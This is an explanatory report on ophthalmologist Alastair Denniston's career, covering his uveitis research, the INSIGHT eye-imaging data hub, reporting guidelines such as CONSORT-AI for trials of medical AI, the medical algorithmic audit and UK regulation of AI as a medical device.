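# Alastair Denniston's career in ophthalmology and medical AI regulation

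## Medical training, eye research and the INSIGHT data hub, 1995 to 2020

Alastair Denniston is an ophthalmologist at University Hospitals Birmingham and Professor of Regulatory Science and Innovation at the University of Birmingham. He is not the Bletchley Park codebreaker of the same name. He chairs the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose 44 recommendations the UK government accepted in October 2026. Regulation matters because an AI program can perform well in a laboratory test but poorly with patients in a clinic, and someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

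Regulatory science is research into how to judge the safety, effectiveness and quality of medical products, and into how well regulation itself works. Denniston's work in this field mostly concerns AI as a medical device, meaning AI software that falls under medical device law because its intended purpose is medical, such as diagnosis. This includes a program that grades retinal photographs for diabetic damage, but not one that books appointments. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), covers both medicines and devices, and set up the commission in September 2025.

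### From general medicine to uveitis

Denniston worked in medicine for many years before he turned to regulation. According to the University of Birmingham's *Professor Alastair Denniston*, he earned a BA in medical sciences from Cambridge in 1995 and a medical degree (MB BChir) there in 1997. He trained in general medicine in Cambridge and then Birmingham, and joined the Royal College of Physicians in 2000 before specialising in eyes. He became a clinical lecturer at Birmingham in 2005, won a Medical Research Council research training fellowship in 2006 and completed a PhD in 2009. University Hospitals Birmingham appointed him consultant, the senior grade of hospital doctor, in 2012. The university made him an honorary professor in 2017, but he did not become its professor of regulatory science until 2024.

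Denniston's clinical specialty is uveitis, inflammation inside the eye that can blind people and usually has no known cause. His PhD thesis, *Regulation of Dendritic Cell Function by the Ocular Microenvironment* (2009), opens with an essay about a patient he calls Anna. She could see two weeks earlier, and he is now helping her fill in the forms to register as blind. He writes that doctors are good at describing uveitis but "as yet, terrible at understanding it".

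The thesis concerns one way a healthy eye limits immune responses. Dendritic cells present fragments of foreign material to T cells, which then multiply and attack. Mature dendritic cells trigger this response well and immature ones poorly, because mature cells carry more MHC, the surface molecule that displays the fragment, and more CD86, which gives the T cell a second activating signal. Denniston hypothesised that aqueous humour, the clear fluid at the front of the eye, normally keeps dendritic cells immature but fails to do so in uveitis.

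He grew dendritic cells from human blood, exposed them to fluid from inflamed or uninflamed eyes, and measured their surface molecules and how strongly they made another person's T cells multiply. Fluid from uninflamed eyes blocked the cells' maturation, as predicted, and the effect depended on cortisol and a signalling protein called TGFβ2. Fluid from inflamed eyes raised one class of MHC but lowered CD86, and the T cells still responded weakly. Denniston and co-workers reported in 2012, in *Aqueous humor suppression of dendritic cell function*, that inflamed fluid suppressed the cells at least as much as normal fluid did. The hypothesis was therefore wrong that this suppression fails in uveitis, and whatever starts an attack presumably bypasses the control rather than switching it off. The samples could not show how, because they came from eyes that were already inflamed. Denniston called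 them snapshots, from which his team was working backwards.

Denniston's work on uveitis also led him to use routine hospital records. People with uveitis often lose sight to cataract, but surgeons lacked reliable figures on how these eyes fare after cataract surgery because most studies had too few patients. *Cataract surgery in uveitis*, by Chu, Dick and colleagues with Denniston as corresponding author, drew on electronic records of operations at eight UK sites between 2010 and 2014 and identified 1,173 eyes with a recorded diagnosis of uveitis. Chan's summary, also called *Cataract surgery in uveitis*, gives vision 12 to 24 weeks after surgery as 0.41 logMAR in these eyes and 0.27 in the other eyes. Higher scores mean worse vision, and 0.1 is one line of the letter chart, so the eyes with uveitis were between one and two lines worse. The study was observational, with few data fields and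 uneven follow-up, and could not show why they did worse. It did give surgeons realistic figures to share with patients before surgery, using only data that hospitals already held.

### Why eyes, and the word "oculomics"

Eye clinics produce large numbers of images. A retinal photograph shows the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to build a cross-section of it. Both are quick and painless, and clinics use much the same format from patient to patient. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London took 23,500 OCT scans in 2008 and more than 330,000 in 2016, according to *Insights into Systemic Disease through Retinal Imaging-Based Oculomics* (Wagner, Fu and colleagues, 2020). Diabetic screening adds photographs that trained staff have already graded, which are the kind of labelled examples a machine learning model needs. University Hospitals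 Birmingham, in *INSIGHT*, puts the NHS total at 25 million eye images a year.

The formats are less uniform than they look. In *AI and the Retina*, Taylor quotes Sharon Fekrat of Duke University, who describes the lack of standardisation as the elephant in the room because a study using one maker's OCT machine is hard to compare with images from another's.

Taylor also interviewed Pearse Keane, a retina specialist at Moorfields and University College London, who received about 1,000 OCT scans a day and had too few experts to read them. To address this, Keane collaborated with the AI company DeepMind. He and Denniston already knew each other's work well, and the University of Birmingham lists joint papers from that period, including one on imaging the arteries at the temple with OCT.

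Oculomics is the use of measurements from the eye to detect or predict disease elsewhere in the body. The Academy of Medical Sciences, in *Professor Alastair Denniston FMedSci*, states that Denniston coined the word, and Keane told Taylor the same. The College of Optometrists, in *Is early diagnosis always better*, dates the coinage to 2019. Wagner and colleagues formally introduced the term in print in a February 2020 review, with Denniston and Keane as the last two authors. Irodi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Oculomics*, credit that review with the term but trace the idea to 1836, when the physician Richard Bright linked loss of vision to kidney disease. In 1866 Xavier Galezowski proposed the name "cerebroscopy" for identifying brain disorders from the back of the eye.

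Machine learning made the old idea look new. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2018 Google model, trained on retinal photographs from more than 280,000 patients, that distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, which ophthalmologists cannot do by eye. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) For major cardiac events the AUC was 0.70, which is better than chance but weak grounds for sending anyone to a cardiologist. Their practical argument was about attendance, since only 12.8% of people took up the free NHS check of heart risk for the over-40s between 2009 and 2013, whereas more than half the population visited an optometrist for an eye check in 2016.

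Such a prediction may not help the patient. Heatley, Keane and Wagner (2026), in *Oculomics and the NHS*, warn that a risk score from a retinal scan may bring anxiety and unnecessary tests unless someone has first decided who will confirm it and who will act on it. Two of the three also wrote the 2020 review, and in 2026 they were still asking for prospective validation, meaning tests on patients whose outcomes have not yet happened.

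### The shortage of usable images

Most groups building eye-imaging models had no hospital archive and used whatever data was public. In *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2020) counted the public datasets. Denniston was the senior author, and Xiaoxuan Liu had worked with him on a 2019 comparison of AI with clinicians. The team screened 3,542 articles from the medical database MEDLINE, read the first ten pages of results from Google and from Google's dataset search, and found 140 distinct datasets.

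The reviewers then tried to get the data. They could download 94 of the datasets. Another 27 were open in theory but had broken links or owners who never replied, and 19 required a licence, an institution's approval or, in one case, £2,250 plus tax. The 94 held 507,724 images, over half of them in three collections. About 74% of the datasets had no information on patients' age, sex or ethnicity, even in summary. One came from sub-Saharan Africa. The datasets hardly covered cataract, trachoma and refractive error, although these and similar priority conditions together cause far more blindness than the diseases the datasets favoured.

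A developer who trained a model on these datasets could not tell whom it would work for. Khan and colleagues called this a form of data poverty, a theme Denniston returned to. Their count reflects December 2019 and misses anything beyond the tenth page of search results. They also accept that restricted datasets may be better than open ones.

### How INSIGHT works

Denniston and Keane had by then begun to build a restricted one, INSIGHT. This NHS-led health data research hub for eye health dates from October 2019. In *INSIGHT*, Moorfields Eye Hospital traces the hub to the 2016 DeepMind collaboration, which left the hospital with computing equipment and people who knew how to prepare scans for research. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, paid for it as one of seven such hubs. Moorfields and University Hospitals Birmingham were the NHS partners. *A Datasheet for the INSIGHT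 Birmingham, Solihull, and Black Country Diabetic Retinopathy* (Kale, Mills and colleagues, 2023) lists the other partners as the University of Birmingham, Roche, Google and the charity Action Against Age-Related Macular Degeneration.

University Hospitals Birmingham states in *Privacy notice INSIGHT* that it and Moorfields are the data controllers, which makes them legally responsible for how anyone uses the records. INSIGHT excludes patients who have registered a national opt-out. *A Datasheet for the INSIGHT Moorfields Cornea Anterior Segment Dataset (CADMUS)* (Balal, Alsafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the remaining records are handled at Moorfields. A secret one-way calculation turns each patient's identity into a code that keeps their visits linked, and INSIGHT then irreversibly anonymises the records before researchers see them. In Birmingham, software also removes the hidden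 information that cameras write into image files.

Any bona fide researcher from a recognised organisation, including a company, may apply for access. INSIGHT staff check the applicant and whether the data suit the project. A Data Trust Advisory Board of patients, members of the public and specialists then considers the likely public benefit and makes a recommendation. The hospital trust that controls the data makes the final decision. If it agrees, the parties negotiate a licence and a price. Birmingham usually provides access through a secure online workspace that does not allow downloads. HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, lists a wait of two to six months for one Moorfields dataset and says that INSIGHT also releases anonymised data to secure workspaces elsewhere.

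One dataset available to applicants is the Birmingham, Solihull and Black Country dataset, which comes from annual screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the small vessels of the retina. The screening programme invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over in its area. Kale and colleagues count 6,202,161 images from 246,180 patients between January 2007 and December 2019. That is about twelve times as many images as in all 94 open datasets in the 2020 review combined. Trained graders assessed the photographs, and a second grader independently assessed any that showed disease. Of 1,360,547 graded episodes, 70% showed no retinopathy.

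The images come with each patient's age, sex, visual acuity and screening outcome, and researchers can request links to hospital records. One such extract linked 1,760,093 images from 61,252 people to their cardiac diagnoses, the kind of data oculomics uses. The links cover only University Hospitals Birmingham's own records, so a heart attack treated at another trust would not appear, and a model trained on the extract could classify that patient as healthy.

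Ethnicity is also missing for 13% of patients, far less than in most public datasets, and the rest are notably diverse (10% Pakistani, 10% Indian, 4% Caribbean). About a fifth of the people the programme invited in 2019 did not respond, and they may well differ from those who came. Each grade applies to an eye rather than a single photograph, and nobody has outlined the individual lesions, so a developer who wants a model to locate damage has to pay for that work separately. Only 65% of images were labelled as showing a left or right eye, so INSIGHT's Birmingham team trained a classifier to label the rest.

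INSIGHT therefore addresses part of the problem that Khan and colleagues described. It is large and documented, and its patient groups are known. But under their classification it is a regulated dataset, not an open one, and its British images do little for the 172 countries where they found no public eye data.

### What it offers in 2026, and who objects

Moorfields took over as lead organisation in September 2022, when the original grant ended. Heatley and colleagues put INSIGHT at more than 30 million retinal images from about two million patients; the Health Research Authority, in *INSIGHT*, had reported about 35 million images in July 2025. The catalogue now also includes a cornea dataset, described by Balal and colleagues, with 945,243 images from 22,482 people. Moorfields Eye Hospital, in *New initiative to transform UK eye health research*, announced £3.7 million of public money over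 four years to link further NHS sites. Moorfields and the University of Birmingham, which both helped to create INSIGHT, call it the world's largest ophthalmic imaging resource. Neither publishes a comparison, but the claim is plausible given INSIGHT's size.

The obvious objection to INSIGHT is that it includes patients' past records without their individual consent. Balal and colleagues state that ethics approval allows this, provided that researchers see nothing identifiable. Patients can opt out, but this safeguard protects only those who know about it. The hospitals say they publicise it.

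Commercial use worries people more. The Open Data Institute, which helped set up the advisory board, cites research in which the public was comfortable with charities using health data but suspicious of drug companies, whose use they cautiously accepted if patients stood to benefit. HDR UK's *INSIGHT eye hub* (2022) describes INSIGHT's first industry licence, from December 2021, for Moorfields data on age-related macular degeneration. The licence was non-exclusive, so the buyer could not shut other researchers out, and the income went towards patient services and the hub's running costs. HDR UK names neither the company nor the price, so outsiders cannot judge whether the NHS got a good deal. The structure is also awkward because the trust that receives the money makes the decisions, with only advice from the independent board.

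It may not be possible to make a retinal image anonymous. Tien Yin Wong of the Singapore National Eye Centre told Taylor that retinal images now count as identifiable, and that he regretted the change because it had stifled data sharing. INSIGHT removes names and file information but has to leave the pixels unchanged for the images to be useful, and a model can estimate age and sex from those pixels. These patients' privacy therefore depends a good deal on the secure workspace and the terms of the licence.

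## Testing medical AI and writing standards for its trials, 2019 to 2024

In 2019, the year INSIGHT began, Denniston and Xiaoxuan Liu started the Birmingham AI and Digital Health Group, which studies how to evaluate health AI, regulate it and bring it into clinics. Liu had a background in ophthalmology, with posts at Moorfields and in Birmingham, and led much of the group's review of published evidence. Melanie Calvert, another Birmingham professor, worked with them on standards for trials. Trials are needed to find out whether a program that eye doctors judge to read scans correctly also benefits patients. Calvert's field is patient-reported outcomes, patients' own accounts of their symptoms and quality of life. From 2020, Calvert also headed the regulatory science centre (BHP-CRSI) that Denniston later directed.

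### The 2019 comparison with clinicians

The group's first large project was a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019), with Denniston as last author, covered medical images of any disease. Most image-reading programs use deep learning, a kind of machine learning based on many-layered neural networks.

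The team searched four databases for January 2012 to June 2019 and found 31,587 studies, of which 82 met the criteria. Only 25 of these included external validation, testing a model on data from patients or places not used to develop it. Only 14 of the 25 tested the model and the professionals on the same sample. In those 14, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for deep learning and 86.4% for professionals, and pooled specificity was 92.5% for deep learning and 90.5% for professionals.

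Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If 2,000 people came for a scan and 200 of them had the disease, then at the pooled rates the program would find 174 of the 200 and wrongly flag 135 of the other 1,800. The professionals would find 173 and wrongly flag 171.

That result did not show that AI was ready for clinics, though it looks like a tie or a slight win for the program. The comparison used only 14 studies, and the 95% confidence interval for the professionals' sensitivity ran from 79.9% to 91.0%, so the programs could have been several points better or worse. The team also took the most accurate result from each study, which tends to inflate the estimates. Across the 69 studies that gave enough data to calculate accuracy, sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100%, so a hospital can tell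 little from the average about the one program it buys.

The share of false alarms also depends on how common the disease is. If only 20 of the 2,000 people had it, as might happen in screening, the same program would find 17 of them and wrongly flag about 149 others. Nine in ten of its alarms would then be false, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

Most of the 82 studies also had no external validation, and models are often less accurate on unfamiliar data. The 2022 review *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a pooled sensitivity of 89% in studies that tested models on in-sample data and 83% in studies that used external data. This gap is only a rough guide to the size of the problem, because the two figures come from different sets of studies and specificity did not fall.

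Denniston stressed that AI had not substantially outperformed human diagnosis, AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Lancet: Many AI studies lack quality and depth* (2019). He also said that fewer than 1% of the articles were robust enough to use. That figure overstates the problem because the team also excluded papers for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as studying heart traces instead of images. The finding about AI's performance concerns image classifiers published by mid-2019, and later systems need their own tests. The complaint about poor reporting stayed relevant for longer, and the team concluded by calling for new reporting standards.

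### How SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI were made

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what researchers must state about a study so that readers can judge the study's quality. Two such checklists already covered randomised controlled trials, but neither dealt with AI. These trials assign participants by chance to an intervention or a comparison so that researchers can credit differences in outcome to the intervention. SPIRIT covers the protocol, the plan that investigators write before a trial starts, and CONSORT covers the report they publish afterwards.

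*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, the extension for trial reports. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, the extension for trial protocols. Liu, Samantha Cruz Rivera, Calvert and Denniston ran the two projects together.

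They first searched the US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in May 2019. It listed 316 trials of AI, of which 62 had finished and 7 had published results. From those trials, the 2019 meta-analysis and advice from other experts, they drew up 29 candidate items. They then invited 169 people to a Delphi survey, in which a panel rates proposals over several rounds to see whether it can agree. The panel included clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, company staff, journal editors, regulators and patients. In the first round 103 people responded, and 91 of them answered the second. Participants scored each item from 1 to 9 for importance and suggested 12 more.

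In January 2020, 31 of the participants met in Birmingham for two days, discussed every item and voted anonymously. An item needed 80% support to be included. The item on poor-quality data failed at first with 77%. After a long discussion the group reworded it, agreed unanimously to vote again, and passed it with 97%. Another 34 people then tried out the draft checklists, which led only to clearer wording. The final versions came out in September 2020, with 14 new items for reports and 15 for protocols.

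This was a careful way to collect opinion, but the experts had little evidence to draw on. Only seven trials had been published, so nobody could test which omissions misled readers. Liu and colleagues list the shortage of trials as a limitation. Denniston was more optimistic at the launch. In a news release quoted in HealthExec's *Healthcare AI researchers have new guidance for speeding lab-to-clinic turnaround*, he said the earlier work had shown the need to "cut through the hype surrounding AI in healthcare".

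### What authors have to state

Six of the 14 CONSORT-AI items concern the AI program and its use. Authors should state which version they tested, how they obtained and selected the input data, and what they did when data were poor or missing. They should also state whether people handled the inputs and what skill that required, what the program produced, and how its output affected decisions. If a skin cancer program gives a percentage, for example, readers need to know whether doctors cut out the lesion at 50% or at 80%.

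Three more items cover the program's purpose. The title or abstract should identify the intervention as AI, name the type of model and state its intended use. The introduction should explain who will use it and where it fits in a patient's care. Two items separate excluding people from excluding data, because a patient who qualifies for a CT scan may still produce a scan too poor for the program to read. The last three cover how each site installed the program, what any analysis of its errors found, and whether others can access it or its code.

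Authors can comply with the item on errors without analysing them, as long as they explain why they did not. Liu and colleagues encourage investigators to compare error rates between groups of patients, but this did not become a separate item. Liu and Denniston later helped to design a fuller procedure for examining errors, the medical algorithmic audit. At the meeting, the group also left out systems that keep learning after deployment, because it knew of no real examples in healthcare.

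A hypothetical trial shows why some of these details matter. Researchers randomly assign 2,000 people with diabetes to screening by an AI program and 2,000 to screening by human graders. Full eye examinations later show that 100 people in the AI group needed treatment. The researchers report that the program detected 90% of these cases, but they omit the program's version, how poor-quality images were handled and any analysis of errors.

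Without the version number, a hospital cannot tell whether the program on sale is the one tested in the trial, because the company may have updated it during or after the trial.

Without the detail on poor images, readers cannot tell whether the 90% covers every patient who needed treatment, or what happened to any who were left out. Perhaps the program rejected the photographs of 20 of the 100 patients as too blurred, and the researchers excluded those patients. It then detected 72 of the other 80, which is 90% of the patients counted but only 72% of everyone who needed treatment. If the clinic sent the 20 to a human grader, they may have come to no harm, though the graders had extra work. If it rebooked them for the following year, some may have lost sight.

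They also cannot learn anything from the eight patients whom the program missed despite readable photographs. Eight misses scattered across clinics might be acceptable, but if seven came from one clinic with a different camera, any hospital with that camera would have a reason not to buy the program.

Researchers who disclosed all of this would satisfy the checklist even if the program had performed badly on the 20 patients. SPIRIT-AI makes it harder for researchers to choose a flattering method after seeing the results, because the protocol states beforehand how they will handle blurred images.

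Denniston also had a smaller part in guidelines for other kinds of study. He co-authored DECIDE-AI (2022) with many others. It covers the first small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients, before a large trial. TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or validate a prediction model, and STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, like those in the 2019 meta-analysis. The University of Birmingham lists all three among the guidelines his group developed or contributed to, whereas the group led SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI.

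### Whether trials followed the guideline

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked the reports of 65 trials published in the two years after the guideline. Denniston and Liu were its last two authors. The median report met 90% of the full checklist, which combines the 14 AI items with 37 from the general CONSORT list. All 65 described the program's output and how it contributed to decisions. Only 20% stated the program's version, and 42% stated whether others could access the program or its code.

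Few authors seem to have used the CONSORT-AI guideline. Ten trials cited it, and 41 cited no reporting guideline. Two of the 52 journals that published the trials required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, although its developers had contacted the editors of more than 110 journals.

The 90% figure is generous. The reviewers counted an item as satisfied if it did not apply, and they did not require reports to name the type of model because they had noticed that abstracts often left it out. They also used AI terms to search for trials, so they were bound to find trials that mentioned AI. Some reviewers, including Liu, had written the guideline, which helped them interpret the items as intended but also gave them a stake in the result. They were still candid about the guideline's faults, reporting that they had trouble separating the item on minimum data standards from the one on poor-quality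 data and could not easily define an error for a program that delivers talking therapy.

Trials that cited CONSORT-AI had a median concordance of 96%, compared with 84% for those that cited no guideline. The guideline may not explain this difference, because careful authors may both report more and look up the right checklist. Trials that cited only the general CONSORT list, which has none of the AI items, reached 92%. Martindale and colleagues had no comparison group from before 2020, and they found no significant change in concordance over the two years. Both trials in journals that required CONSORT-AI scored 100%, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

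A trial can be fully reported and still provide weak evidence. The 65 trials had a median of 186 participants, 60% took place at a single centre, and the reviewers did not assess them for bias. Only one took place solely in England.

### Later reviews and chatbots

Later reviews found many of the same gaps. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) found that trials in general practice adequately reported 65% of the applicable items, according to *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper also cites a 2023 review of trials in ophthalmology, Denniston's specialty, which found none that reported performance errors.

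Ko and colleagues, a South Korean team, assessed 74 reports of 73 trials, published between 2023 and early 2026. Nearly all the trials tested large language models, often as chatbots that gave patients information or mental health support. Only nine reports cited CONSORT-AI.

| What authors should state | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|
| The program's output | 100% | 95% |
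| How the output affected decisions | 100% | 51% |
| How the program fitted into each site | 98% | 28% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36% |
| Minimum standard for input data | 74% | 4% |
| Handling of poor or missing data | 63% | 0% |
| Access to the program or code | 42% | 42% |
| Version | 20% | 23% |

Ko and colleagues split each item into the requirements in its explanatory text, gave credit only when a paper met them all, and left out items that did not apply. The difference between the columns is therefore not evidence that reporting got worse. The version figure is the most telling because it was very low even under the more lenient scoring of 2024.

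Some CONSORT-AI items fit chatbots badly. Researchers can set a minimum resolution for scans, but patients make up their questions on the spot. It is also harder to identify the version tested, because several models with different abilities have shared the name GPT-4 and companies update them without notice. CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any question), and only 27% of the reports gave it. It also has no item for settings such as temperature, which controls how much answers vary. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4o's leading diagnosis on four emergency cases was right every time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% of the time at 1.

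Reports that cited CONSORT-AI satisfied 64.0% of applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the rest. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference remained significant for only two items, access and human involvement in handling inputs, and version reporting was no better in reports that cited the checklist. Wider use of the 2020 checklist would therefore fix only part of the problem, and Ko and colleagues call for an extension designed for generative AI.

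*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) and *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) replaced the versions of the lists that the AI guidelines extend. They incorporated material from the extensions on harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments, but not from the AI extensions. In *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, Moher, Boutron and colleagues planned to ask the developers of existing extensions to update them. They also wanted fewer extensions, because a library of reporting guidelines already held 262 and authors were getting confused.

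Neither SPIRIT-AI nor CONSORT-AI appears to have been revised by October 2026, when Ko and colleagues were still using the 2020 checklist. Authors who want to follow both sets of rules have to combine AI items written for the old general lists with the updated lists, which now have a section on open science covering trial registration, protocol access and data sharing.

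## From research standards to advice on regulation, 2020 to 2025

From 2020 Denniston took on several posts concerned with how regulators, hospitals and manufacturers should make the decisions that reporting guidelines such as CONSORT-AI leave to them. Even a fully reported trial of an AI program may not show a hospital whether the program will work with its own scanners and patients. The trial also does not determine whether a company may sell the program, or who has to act if it starts to miss cancers two years later.

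### The posts and the centres

Calvert's centre, BHP-CRSI, opened in May 2020 with Denniston leading its work on AI, according to Birmingham Health Partners' *Regulation matters*. The centre belongs to an alliance of local universities and NHS organisations. Its researchers study the regulation of medicines and devices, train people in the subject and advise on policy. Soon after the launch, they called for a national strategy for regulatory science, supported by funding and training.

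By 2022 Denniston was the centre's deputy director, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*. In 2024 he became its director and took up the university's chair in Regulatory Science and Innovation. The university's *Birmingham Health Partners Centre for Regulatory Science and Innovation director appointed*, whose text is undated, gives him the title of the new chair and mentions that he and Liu had won money to explore a national AI regulation network, which did not yet exist.

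The government had meanwhile appointed him to the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent expert committee that advises ministers on how to change regulation so that useful new technology arrives quickly and safely. The Council now sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *RHC minutes August 2020 September 2024* list Denniston at a meeting on 14 August 2020. He said on his appointment that he wanted regulation to become "dramatically faster" while protecting people at least as well as before.

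CERSI-AI, the UK Centre of Excellence for Regulatory Science in AI and Digital HealthTech, followed in January 2025, with Denniston as executive director. It looks for problems in how the UK regulates health AI and develops tools and guidance to fix them. The University of Birmingham's *New national Centre of Excellence in AI and digital health* lists Innovate UK, the Medical Research Council, the Office for Life Sciences and the MHRA as funders, together offering up to £1 million. The MHRA, as the regulator, was therefore helping to pay for advice on its own rules. The founding partners also included health technology companies and a trade association, so outsiders have reason to check whose interests the guidance serves.

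RADIANT is a different centre, led by Brunel University of London, with the same funders and a very similar subject. The UK government's *Centres of Excellence for Regulatory Science and Innovation (CERSIs)* (December 2025) lists both among seven centres due to finish in early 2026, and gives their objectives but no results.

### The medical algorithmic audit

A program can be accurate on average and still fail badly for one kind of patient. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding such failures before a hospital adopts a program and while it is in use. Denniston and the Australian radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner were joint senior authors. The team adapted a five-step method that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-workers designed for organisations auditing their own AI, and illustrated it with a program that detects hip fractures.

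The audit starts with scoping. The auditors write down what the program is for, what good it should do and which outcomes would be unacceptable. The hip program, for instance, should get patients to an orthopaedic ward and into surgery sooner.

Auditors then map the patient's route through the clinic, before and after the program runs, and list and score what could go wrong. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Auditors can also score how easily staff would notice a failure, but the hip audit left this out because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures. The combined scores only rank the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against picking a score below which a program counts as safe.

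The third step is to collect the evidence, including earlier test results, descriptions of the datasets and, if possible, access to the program. Companies rarely share their code, but a hospital can learn most of what it needs by running the program on new cases and checking its answers. The full training data matter less than one might expect, because a model can make almost no errors on them and still do poorly on other data.

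The next step, testing, is the hardest to standardise. The auditors read through the errors for patterns, compare accuracy between groups of patients, and try to provoke failures with difficult or altered inputs. Among the hip program's errors, they noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints, so they labelled every such patient in the data. The program was wrong in 50% of these cases, compared with 2.5% of all cases.

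An average error rate can easily hide this. Suppose 1,000 people had scans and 20 had abnormal bones. The program could get 10 of those 20 wrong and only 15 of the other 980, and its overall error rate would still be 2.5%.

Another example in the paper is a program that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Doctors insert the drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the program did best on patients they had already diagnosed.

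In the last step, reflection, the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, change its alarm threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital cannot change the model, but it can have a person check the output, exclude certain patients or stop using the program. It can also agree a minimum level of performance in advance and withdraw the program automatically if results fall below it. For the hip program, the auditors suggested excluding patients with deformed bones if further monitoring confirmed the problem. Liu and colleagues recognise that excluding groups for whom the program does not work risks leaving them with worse care.

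The audit has practical weaknesses too. Small groups produce unreliable figures, and anyone who tests enough groups will find a difference by chance, so a suspicious result needs confirming in a larger sample. Once a program is in routine use, hospitals often have no record of the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest using reports of harm and feedback from staff as a partial substitute.

Few clinicians have the mix of clinical and computing skills that an audit requires. Liu and colleagues prefer hospitals and developers to do the audit together, but leave open who should carry it out. In written evidence to Parliament in November 2022, Denniston's group, under the name the AI and Digital Healthcare Group, said it had carried out such audits in the NHS and found them valuable but demanding of staff time. It compared hospitals to airlines, which pay for ground crew as well as pilots. The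 comparison is a good argument for budgeting for audits, but it does not show that a short-staffed hospital has the staff or money for them, and the group gave no figure for the hours or the cost.

### The Council's report and health data poverty

Denniston led the Regulatory Horizons Council's report *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device* (2022), supported by fellow member Parag Vyas and a team of civil servants. They asked clinicians, companies, regulators and others first where the UK system fell short of the minimum needed to keep patients safe, and then where it fell short of the best in the world.

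Capacity came up in almost every interview. Manufacturers certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, and organisations known as approved bodies, rather than the MHRA, assess the rest before sale. There were far too few approved bodies, and the MHRA had lost both money and experienced staff just as Brexit gave it more to do. The AI and Digital Healthcare Group told Parliament that most manufacturers faced delays of more than 12 months.

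The Council saw no need for a separate AI regulator or much new law. It wanted a "legislatively light" system that relied on standards and guidance, because officials can update these faster than Parliament can change legislation. It conceded that companies may dispute guidance, in which case a court has to decide what the law requires.

The bigger technical worry was that programs fail on patients unlike those they were trained on. One reason is health data poverty, in which people cannot benefit from an innovation because too little of the data represents them. A model trained on few examples from a group is likely to do worse for that group, and if the test data also contain few examples, nobody can tell how much worse. Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, had only one dataset in the 2020 review of public eye images. A hospital there that bought an eye-screening program built on those public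 images would have little evidence that it was accurate for local patients.

STANDING Together, which the Council lists among existing work on bias, is a project on standards for diverse and inclusive health data. Under its standards, people who make datasets should document who is in them, who is missing and any known biases. People who use the data should check how those gaps affect different groups and report what they find. A buyer can learn from this documentation which patients are missing, though it does not fill the gaps. Collecting more data would not remove all bias either, because a large and varied dataset can still contain doctors' prejudices, for example in scores based on their subjective judgement.

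The Council wanted manufacturers to report accuracy by age, sex and ethnicity even where the groups were too small for a formal comparison. Some companies replied that they could not get such data. The Council answered that the regulator could let them collect it after the product went on sale, as a condition of monitoring. This is practical, but it means that companies would learn how accurate a product is for the least-studied patients only after it was in use on them. The Council's interviewees also said that marginalised groups may distrust the authorities who want their data.

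Denniston has often said that AI should be "safe for all" and not just "safe on average". This standard is deliberately weaker than equal accuracy. The Council argued that no program performs identically in every possible group, that some differences are trivial, and that requiring equality could keep every product off the market. It would therefore approve a program that was safe for everyone but better for some, provided the manufacturer kept trying to close the gap. The argument is convincing, but someone still has to decide how inaccurate a program can be for a minority before it stops being safe.

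The 15 recommendations cover a product from design to withdrawal. Before sale, manufacturers should show that they have dealt with bias and with poor performance in new settings, and explain how far users can understand the way the program reaches its results. "Black box" models, whose workings nobody can follow, would need more clinical evidence, but the Council did not propose banning them. Before a program is used in a hospital, the hospital and the manufacturer should check that it works there, perhaps with a silent trial, in which the program runs on current patients' data without influencing their care. They should also agree who will monitor the program and what the hospital will do if it has to be withdrawn.

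After that, the Council wanted systematic post-market surveillance, which means monitoring a product for faults and harm once it is in use. This matters more for AI than for most devices because an AI program's accuracy can change when incoming data stop resembling its training data, a problem called performance drift. Even a scanner's software upgrade can cause it. The Council proposed the medical algorithmic audit as one way to monitor programs.

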